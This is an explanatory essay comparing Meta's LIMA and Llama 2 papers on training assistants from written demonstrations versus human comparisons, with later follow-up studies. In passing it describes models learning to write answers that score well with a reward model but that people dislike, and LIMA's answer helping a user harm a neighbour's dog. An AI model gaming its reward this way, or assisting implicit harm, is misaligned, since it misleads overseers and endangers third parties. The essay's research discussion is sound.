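# Demonstrations versus comparisons: the LIMA and Llama 2 papers and later tests

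## What did each paper claim, and where do the claims conflict?

A large language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train it to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. The second phase, post-training, includes all the later training that shapes how the model answers. People contribute to it mainly by writing good answers for the model to imitate or by judging answers that the model wrote.

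In 2023, two papers from Meta reached different conclusions about these two forms. In May, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that a thousand well-chosen written answers are enough to make a good assistant, because the model has already learned nearly everything it needs in pretraining. In July, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model trained on written answers is limited by the skill of the people who write them, and that training on judgements between answers avoids this limit.

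### One prompt, two kinds of training

Touvron and colleagues print a prompt by one of their annotators, the workers who write and label training data. It asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. A base model might respond with the poem, but it might equally continue with more homework requests or the footer of a web page, since all of these follow such sentences somewhere on the internet. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example of this behavior from a large base model in Meta's later Llama 3.1 family. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks on the Gregorian calendar.

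The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Here the annotator writes the answer as well as the prompt, and the pair is a demonstration. In this case the answer was ten rhymed lines, starting with "Hydrogen comes first as element number one." Training goes through that answer token by token. At each position the model has the prompt and the annotator's text so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training adjusts the model to lower the loss

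$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the annotator's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. After "Hydrogen comes first as element number", the target is "one", and the update makes "one" likelier in that place. The prompt's own tokens stay out of the sum, so the model learns to answer requests and not to compose them. Otherwise this is the loss from pretraining, applied to different text.

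The poem has 87 words, so this one demonstration supplies roughly a hundred targets, all weighted equally. The line for oxygen, "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make", is barely English, but training pushes the model towards it as hard as towards the good lines.

The second remedy starts from a comparison. The annotator writes only the prompt, two variants of the model each produce a poem, and the annotator picks the better one. Llama 2's annotators also rated how much better it was. The choice itself gives at most one bit of information about two whole answers. It doesn't show which line decided the matter or what a still better poem would look like.

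Touvron and colleagues pooled more than a million such choices to train a reward model. This is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for a whole answer in place of probabilities for the next token. Its basic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The value of $\sigma$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. If both poems score the same, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen poem leads by two points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to every poem would change nothing. After training, the reward model can score any new poem by itself, with no annotator present.

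Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The Llama 2 team did this in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the developers fine-tune it on the one with the highest score. This is nearly the same as SFT, except that the model wrote the target answer and the reward model selected it. The second method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the tokens of a newly written answer more or less likely according to the answer's score. It also adds a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Without the penalty, the model can learn to write answers that score well but that people dislike.

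Demonstrations and comparisons differ in how they train the model as well as in who writes the text. Lambert points out that SFT updates the model per token, towards one specific response, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by the source of the text, which is experts' answers for SFT and the model's own output for reinforcement learning.

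### The two claims

Zhou and colleagues called their claim the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" for roughly what others call post-training. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which of the many formats it has picked up to use in answering people. A base model can produce many kinds of text, including forum quarrels, encyclopaedia entries, advertisements and the answers of a patient, helpful assistant. On this view, post-training makes the assistant's manner the default.

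If alignment is largely a matter of style, as the hypothesis holds, then developers can tune a base model well enough "with a rather small set of examples". This corollary is the part of the hypothesis that an experiment can check directly. Success with a thousand demonstrations supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because a few examples might also suffice if the test prompts demand little beyond the right style.

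Zhou and colleagues also took their results as evidence that pretraining matters more than either large-scale instruction tuning (SFT on very large sets of demonstrations) or reinforcement learning. They called RLHF "a supposedly superior alignment method".

Many on the Llama 2 team also preferred demonstrations at first for their "denser signal", a target for every token, and thought of reinforcement learning as unstable and rather obscure. Touvron and colleagues came to favour comparisons, arguing that even good annotators write unevenly. A model that imitates them learns their bad answers too, and its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People arguably differ less when comparing two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. Annotators can also recognise an answer that is better than any they could have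 written, much as people who cannot paint can judge a painting. Lambert treats this gap between judging and writing as one of the core intuitions for why comparisons work so well.

The Llama 2 paper then went further and posited that the superior writing abilities of language models "are fundamentally driven by RLHF".

The papers conflict most sharply over what a model learns from a demonstration. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the model learns the format, and the quality of its poem comes from pretraining. An annotator's clumsy line about oxygen should then do little harm, and the annotator's skill need not limit the model. If the annotator's skill does limit the model, then the model is imitating quality as well as format, and it needs something other than demonstrations to surpass the annotator.

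### Where the papers agree

The two papers came from closely connected teams. Most of LIMA's authors worked at Meta, and two of them, Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao, also co-wrote the Llama 2 paper. Its acknowledgments list two more, Mike Lewis and Omer Levy, as early reviewers.

The two papers mostly agree about demonstrations. Under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", the Llama 2 team described setting aside millions of examples from third-party datasets in favour of far fewer but better ones from its own annotators. It called its findings "similar in spirit" to LIMA's. The papers agree less closely on how many demonstrations are needed. The Llama 2 team judged tens of thousands to be enough and stopped at 27,540, more than 27 times LIMA's thousand. It stopped because the model's own answers often rivalled the handwritten ones, so comparisons seemed a better use of annotators' time.

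For safety, the Llama 2 team switched entirely to RLHF even sooner, after a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. This doesn't contradict the claimed ceiling, which is the level of the best annotators, not the average one. But it suggests that a model can learn a manner of answering from demonstrations and add detail that the annotators didn't include, which is close to LIMA's claim.

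Both papers also discuss the resources their methods require. Zhou and colleagues conceded that good demonstrations take great mental effort to write and that this work is hard to scale up. Touvron and colleagues praised reinforcement learning partly because it saved time and money.

The Llama 2 paper also credits pretraining with a good deal. The team started its reward models from chat models so that they would benefit from knowledge acquired in pretraining. It also fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations tied to particular dates, such as a question about how long ago Barack Obama became president. The model then seemed to handle time well in general, and the team concluded that language models had learned the concept of time from next-token prediction to a greater extent than people had assumed. That conclusion is consistent with the emphasis Zhou and colleagues place on pretraining.

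### Three questions in one dispute

The LIMA and Llama 2 papers address at least three separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

One question is how many demonstrations are useful. Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the number of examples, and in separate experiments they varied the examples' quality and diversity. Touvron and colleagues' report of what worked during development is informative, but they did not present a controlled comparison of dataset sizes.

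Another question is whether comparisons add something that more demonstrations would not. LIMA offers only indirect evidence, because Zhou and colleagues trained no model on comparisons. They evaluated LIMA against finished products, some of which had gone through RLHF, but those products also differed from LIMA in their base models and training data. Touvron and colleagues came closer by following their own models from SFT through successive rounds of RLHF, which tests whether comparisons help once the demonstrations have stopped. To test whether there is a ceiling on what demonstrations can teach, they would have needed a second model with the same base and the same annotation budget, spent on more and better demonstrations. They reported no such model, so the ceiling sounds plausible but is untested in their paper.

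The last question is whether post-training creates capability or draws it out, which neither paper tested. Zhou and colleagues inferred that capability comes from pretraining because their model needed so little further training. Llama 2's claim that RLHF drives superior writing relies on a mechanism compatible with this view, although the claim sounds like the opposite. An annotator can only prefer a poem that some version of the model has already written, and rejection sampling selects the model's best outputs and makes them more common. Repeated over many rounds, this might carry a model well beyond where it started, at which point it becomes hard to distinguish creating capability from drawing it out.

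The claims conflict partly because the hypothesis uses the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", which were never precisely defined, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Supporters have argued that adaptation needs few examples, that it changes few of a model's parameters, or that a good prompt can replace it. Critics have assumed that a model that already has a capability should need very little training to reach its best performance, and have called the hypothesis incomplete when the model needs more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretraining makes this program short for many otherwise complex tasks. They don't specify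 how short the program must be to count as "superficial".

The superficial alignment hypothesis is still in dispute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) claims that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. *Represented but misread* (2026) limits the hypothesis to how models represent a text internally and denies that it holds for the model as a whole. Lambert agrees that base models set most of a final model's potential but rejects the hypothesis, because reaching that potential can take a great deal of training. In Lambert's view, a few thousand examples can change how a model chats without improving harder skills as much. Lambert also expects the idea that post-training draws out existing abilities to hold mainly for light post-training, now that developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

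## Are a thousand demonstrations enough?

Zhou and colleagues based their argument on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, which had varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the rest from websites where people answer questions or post guides and stories.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
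| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the LIMA team | 200 | 334 |

Super-Natural Instructions is an older collection of language tasks such as summarising. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. The team took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and their top answers, if those answers scored at least 10. They then filtered out answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

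The wikiHow articles are so long that they make up almost half of the training text, while the team's own examples make up about a tenth. LIMA is therefore only partly a test of purpose-written demonstrations. The team also chose many of the answers partly by votes, which are judgements of quality much like those the Llama 2 team collected from annotators.

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, for 15 passes over this data. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, which normally means overfitting, but ChatGPT gave higher grades to the answers it wrote. Because this usual signal for when to stop was misleading, the team chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by hand, using 50 spare prompts.

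### What the headline figures count

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group within the team. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and could mark either as significantly better or call it a tie. LIMA's answer won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

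Counting ties this way makes LIMA look better. Against Claude, workers preferred LIMA's answer 24% of the time and Claude's 54%, with 22% ties. By the same rule, Claude was "equal or preferred" in 76% of cases, and without the ties LIMA won 31%. Workers also preferred Bard's answer more often than LIMA's, even though LIMA was "equal or preferred" in 58% of cases. A tie meant only that the worker saw no significant difference, which is weaker than judging the two answers equally good.

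LIMA won more often than it lost against DaVinci003 and against a model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset. The Alpaca comparison is cleaner because both models started from the same 65B base model. It is good evidence that a small, carefully chosen dataset can beat a much larger one, though it doesn't test RLHF.

The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers itself. It rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed, so the model could do more than copy familiar kinds of answer.

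### Better data, more data and 30 dialogues

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality raised the average grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times more filtered data brought no improvement. Filtered Stack Exchange data also beat the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The team attributed this to Stack Exchange's more diverse prompts but acknowledged that the two sources differ in other ways.

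Grades stayed flat as examples were added, which is the paper's most direct evidence that a small dataset is enough, but the grading scale weakens that evidence. The instructions given to ChatGPT distinguished a 5 from a 6 mainly by how well the answer was organised, and mentioned headings, numbered lists and bullet points. If more examples had improved the model's reasoning but not its layout, the grades could easily have stayed the same. All the added examples also came from Stack Exchange, so the experiment doesn't show whether more varied data would have helped.

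Training on a few dialogues made LIMA much better at conversation. Its original data contained no dialogues, and in 10 test conversations the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 dialogues, retrained from the base model and repeated the test with the same opening prompts. Failures fell to 1 in 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The sample was only 10 conversations, graded by the developers, but the change is too large to dismiss. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so this result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis better than the comparisons with commercial products do.

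### Safety and reliability

Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and their answers all partly or fully refused. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it. Zhou and colleagues conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

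*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) applied LIMA's method to Llama 2 base models and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. The 7B model's harm score, where lower is better, rose from 3.84 to 4.63 after this training. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had put through full post-training, scored 1.00. LIMA's data apparently made the model more willing to answer without reliably teaching it when to refuse.

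Critics raised related objections in 2023. LIMA reported no results on standard benchmarks, and its team supplied most of the safety prompts. The team had not tested the rival models on those prompts, so there was nothing to compare the 80% with. The critics also argued that preference tests don't measure how rare bad answers are, though making them rare is a main purpose of RLHF. A chatbot that writes slightly nicer answers but abuses one user in ten could still win such a test. Others thought the criticism was overstated, since many benchmarks are also flawed and GPT-4 was the strongest model available for comparison.

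### When answers are right or wrong

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, then tested them on that task. The tasks were grade-school maths, coding, following instructions and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Performance kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law:

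$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, which would be about 1.15 if $b$ were 5. The curve showed no plateau at a thousand examples, though it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The same team then fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on examples of the test task. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA copy answered 14.7% correctly and the copy trained on maths problems 46.5%. On multihop questions the scores were 21% and 36%. Both copies had the same number of examples, so the difference shows that the kind of example matters. The evidence on quantity comes from the power-law curves.

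The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers, using the instructions from LIMA's own preference test. On the maths problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. The maths copy scored 31.8 percentage points higher, so it must have been right where the LIMA copy was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if all the ties were among these problems, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all the problems.

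The likely reason is style. The LIMA copy answered like a chatbot, while the maths copy wrote the terse chain of sub-questions found in its training data. GPT-4o did not always make this mistake, since it preferred the more accurate copy on multihop questions by 57% to 20%. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, which tracks correctness only if the judge notices errors and cares about them more than presentation. A high win rate on open-ended prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached its potential in maths. This doesn't overturn the results of LIMA's human evaluation, which used mostly open-ended prompts.

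Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes to see what the models had learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gains, because the maths models improved similarly on GSM1k, a newer benchmark with private questions.

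The team also challenged the claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. It wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended, and supplied the relevant event in the prompt. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, the base model scored 34%, a copy fine-tuned on LIMA's data scored 48%, and a copy fine-tuned on multihop reasoning scored 71%. The reasoning examples contained none of the new facts, so they had improved how the model used information, which is a capability even if the base model already had some trace of it. All these experiments used SFT on narrow tasks, and the researchers left open how training on one task affects the others.

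### A thousand examples of reasoning

Two projects in 2025 seemed to show that a small dataset is also enough for difficult maths. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on 800 worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. The same starting model reached 50.2% after fine-tuning on 114,000 examples from another dataset, and only 6.5% after fine-tuning on 100,000 from a third.

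However, stronger models had written the solutions. The team sampled them from DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a smaller model distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs), all of which already reasoned at length. From tens of millions of problems, the team kept 2,125 that the distilled model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. It then ranked the solutions by length and by the frequency of words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore". These criteria largely measure style, so LIMO's success fits the idea that a few examples can bring out a way of thinking that the model can already use.

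Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been post-trained before LIMO began, so more than 800 examples contributed to the result. An earlier version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

The other project, s1, used 1,000 examples with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its successor, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek R1 instead (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). Both versions also use "budget forcing", which shortens or prolongs the model's reasoning as it answers, so the examples don't account for all of their performance. LIMO and s1 show that a model can learn a great deal from a small dataset written by a stronger model, but not that people could write equally useful examples.

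### Changing the prompt or the last layer

If post-training mostly selects a style, a good prompt might replace it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt containing general instructions and three example answers. On the paper's own set of 1,000 prompts, strong base models with URIAL matched or beat their post-trained versions. The paper also checked Llama 2-Chat's answers token by token and found that 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's most likely token at that position. Most of the large differences involved stylistic words such as "However" or "Thank".

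In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that URIAL almost always trailed the official post-trained versions on MT-Bench, a test with a follow-up question for each prompt. The gap was larger on the follow-ups. With Llama-3-70B, URIAL averaged 6.40 and the official version averaged 8.74. Part of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing tokens. With those settings and no examples, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

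In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave base models examples along with rough hints about what the answer should contain. The base models' answers were as similar to post-trained models' answers as those were to each other. This supports the hypothesis, but the hints supplied some of the content, and similar answers aren't necessarily correct.

Chen and colleagues trained only the base model's output layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate Llama 2-Chat. This recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's improvement over the base model on grade-school maths and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. The 7B model's maths accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

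One of their examples also shows that counting changed tokens can mislead, because a single token decided whether the answer was right. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the modified model set out the sum neatly but answered $894, while the chat model gave the correct $694. The base model would also have written an 8 where the chat model wrote a 6.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

The 2026 test by Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not repeat LIMA's human comparisons. It used their shortest-program measure to put examples, prompts and changes to a model's weights on a single scale, treating each as part of a program that adapts the model to a task. Formally, the complexity of a task is

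$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P$ a program. $P_\theta$ is that program with access to the weights. Its length includes its own code and any examples, prompt or new weights it contains, but not $\theta$ or standard software libraries.

The researchers compress examples using the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. This bit count is the SFT loss measured in bits. A demonstration that closely resembles what the base model would have written therefore adds very few bits to the program.

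On GSM8K, the unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the score of one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of the program was code, leaving at most about 1,500 bits for anything specific to the task. This is strong evidence that the model could already do much of the maths and needed only a little information to apply it.

A higher score of 78.4% required a program of about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as long, and even the longest programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Under the new definition, a short program only has to reach a chosen target, and the last few points may require any amount of information, so both sets of results can be correct. But this is a weaker claim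 than many readers took from LIMA, and a developer who wants the best possible maths model still needs the extra training.

A short program may also have taken a lot of work to produce, which its length doesn't measure. If developers use 395,000 maths examples to train a small set of additional weights, only the weights count towards the length. The measure therefore can't show that a thousand demonstrations would have been enough.

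Full post-training still made a considerable difference. With the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, using a program of about 6 gigabytes. With the post-trained version, they reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised the score. Some of the gain from post-training may reflect familiarity with the benchmark, since SmolLM3's post-training data included questions derived from GSM8K's training set.

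All the program lengths are upper bounds. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers could only try several methods and record the shortest programs that worked. The 4,358-bit program reaches 72.2%, but a shorter one may exist. If it does, adaptation is more superficial than the recorded length suggests. The researchers also had no practical way to estimate how long a program would need to be without the pretrained model, so they could not measure how much pretraining had shortened it.

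## Do comparisons teach more than written demonstrations?

LIMA's team trained no model on comparisons, so the case for using them starts with Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues first fine-tuned on public instruction data and then on their own 27,540 demonstrations. To check the quality of the demonstrations, they reviewed 180 of them alongside answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and the team moved most of its annotation effort to comparisons. The sample was small, the team judged it themselves, and the paper doesn't report how often the model's answers were as good.

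The team then collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because more annotators joined and they got faster with practice. The annotators kept judging answers from the latest versions of the model, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answer it hasn't seen.

The team used these comparisons to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, then added PPO. The team did rejection sampling only with the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers selected from it, so at that stage the smaller models were learning from demonstrations written by a larger model.

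The third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines. The team solved the problem by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

### Is judging more reliable than writing?

Llama 2's case for comparisons, in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", depends partly on annotators judging answers more consistently than they write them. Touvron and colleagues called this only "arguably" true and reported no measure of how much the annotators' writing varied. Their results show that the judgements varied a good deal. In the final human evaluation, three people judged each pair of answers for helpfulness. Their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the two models were evenly matched. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness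 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Despite this noise, comparisons can still be the better training data if the errors average out over a million of them.

An invented example shows what selection can do when the judge is perfect. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The average answer scores 5, while the best of $n$ answers scores on average

$$10 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

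The best of four therefore averages 8. Fine-tuning on those answers moves the model towards 8, even though no person wrote any of them. Each extra sample adds less, so the best of nine averages 9 but it takes 99 samples to reach 9.9. A poor judge also loses much of the gain. When choosing between two answers, a perfect judge would average 6.7, but one who was right only 63% of the time, however far apart the answers were, would average about 5.4. Real judges should do better, because they make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality.

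Selection alone never produces an answer that scores 11. If the retrained model merely writes its old 8s and 9s more often, training has made existing good answers more common without adding capability. But if the new model's answers spread out again around 8, a few may score 11, and the next round can select those. Llama 2's repeated rounds could produce this kind of improvement. Demonstrating it would require showing that the final model writes answers the SFT model wouldn't produce even in thousands of attempts, and the paper doesn't test this. Users benefit either way, since they usually see one answer rather than the best of four.

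### What Llama 2's results measured

The largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of human comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost about 32.5%. According to the paper, the roughly 4,000 prompts included no coding or reasoning, although one of its sample prompts is a percentage problem about jelly beans that includes a request to show the working.

The team had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a set of standing instructions about being helpful, safe and honest. When it removed those instructions from ChatGPT's input, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%, a change larger than the gap between the models. The two models seem roughly level on these prompts. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the result provides little evidence about whether comparisons teach more than demonstrations.

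The paper cites two studies of ChatGPT to support its claim that RLHF drives the superior writing of language models, but neither tested that claim. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested classification rather than writing. They had ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. Its accuracy, measured against the labels of trained human annotators, was about 25 percentage points higher than that of crowd workers.

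The other study comes closer. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) asked people to rate one-sentence explanations of why a tweet was hateful. ChatGPT's explanations scored 5.39 out of 7 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, with no significant difference in how informative they were. The human explanations came from an existing dataset and could be as terse as "non-white people are enemies". Neither study compared ChatGPT with a version trained only on demonstrations, so ChatGPT's advantage could have come from any stage of training.

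### Scores on a shared test

AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 prompts, allows a rough comparison between LIMA and Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 judges each model's answers against those of DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA also faced. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, list these win rates, including those of their own model, Humpback:

| Model | Base model | Post-training | Win rate (%) |
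|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 33B | LLaMA | SFT | 54.97 |
| Guanaco 33B | LLaMA | SFT on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples | 65.96 |
| OpenAssistant 33B | LLaMA | SFT and RLHF | 66.52 |
| LIMA 65B | LLaMA | SFT on 1,000 examples | 62.70 |
| Humpback 65B | LLaMA | SFT on 45,000 examples | 83.71 |
| Humpback 70B | Llama 2 | SFT on 45,000 examples | 87.94 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2 | SFT and RLHF | 92.66 |

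Humpback, also from Meta, began with 3,200 demonstrations written by people. The team trained one model to work backwards from an answer to a prompt that might have produced it, then used it to write prompts for passages from the web. Another model rated the resulting pairs, and the team fine-tuned on the best of them. Nearly all the answers were therefore text that people had written for other purposes.

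Llama 2-Chat is 30 points ahead of LIMA, but it also has a newer base model and far more demonstrations and comparisons. Humpback scored 21 points more than LIMA on the same base model without RLHF. Moving to the Llama 2 base added 4 points, which left it less than 5 points behind Llama 2-Chat. More and better demonstrations could therefore account for most of the gap between LIMA and Llama 2-Chat. The remaining gap may come from comparisons, but Llama 2-Chat also had over 400 times as many human-annotated examples as Humpback.

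Humpback still relied on some human judgement, because its 3,200 demonstrations were answers that OpenAssistant's annotators had ranked highest. The later filtering by a model also resembles rejection sampling, except that the candidates came from web pages instead of the model's own answers.

The OpenAssistant models are more closely matched, and RLHF raised the win rate by almost 12 points. Yet Guanaco, fine-tuned on only 9,000 examples from the same dataset, came within a point of the RLHF version. This suggests that RLHF was partly compensating for poorly chosen demonstrations.

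Comparisons can also come from a model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained the Llama 2 70B base model into an assistant called Dromedary-2, which judged pairs of its own answers by written principles such as conciseness. A reward model was then trained on these judgements. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of 10, the assistant scored 6.91 after SFT and 7.37 after PPO, while Llama 2-Chat scored 6.88. The gain after PPO is better evidence for comparisons than the lead over Llama 2-Chat, although the PPO stage also added 7,500 maths prompts.

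Sun and colleagues report using no human comparisons for Dromedary-2, but they first trained the reward model on other data, including 160,000 human preferences from an Anthropic dataset. The result shows that a developer can avoid collecting new human comparisons, but not that human comparisons are unnecessary.

### The same answers, used in two ways

A cleaner experiment would start from one model and use the same answers once as demonstrations and once in comparisons. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this with model-written answers in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took an existing set of comparisons and removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two copies of each of two already post-trained Llama 3 models. One copy learned to imitate the preferred answers through SFT, and the other learned from the pairs through direct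 preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

In a further test, the 8B model learned from its own answers. For DPO, the researchers paired each of these with an answer from the weaker 3B model and treated the 8B model's answer as the better one. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and other skills:

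| Model and preferred answers | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT pulled the models down towards the weaker answers, while DPO improved them slightly. When the researchers reversed the pairs in the last test, so that the 3B model's answers counted as better, the score fell to 63.2. The gain therefore came from which answers were preferred, not from DPO itself. This is good evidence for the central idea in Llama 2's argument, that a model can learn from a comparison between two answers to do better than either.

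In another of their experiments, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. The average was 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings, and 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. After DPO, nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned to add headings from examples with fewer than it already used. It hadn't learned when to stop, which shows why the Llama 2 team penalised drift from the starting model.

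The difference is visible in a simplified preference loss that Geng and colleagues analyse:

$$-\big(\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$. Training on the first term alone would be SFT on the preferred answer, including its flaws. The second term pushes the model away from the rejected answer, so flaws that the two answers share tend to cancel, and the model learns mostly from their differences.

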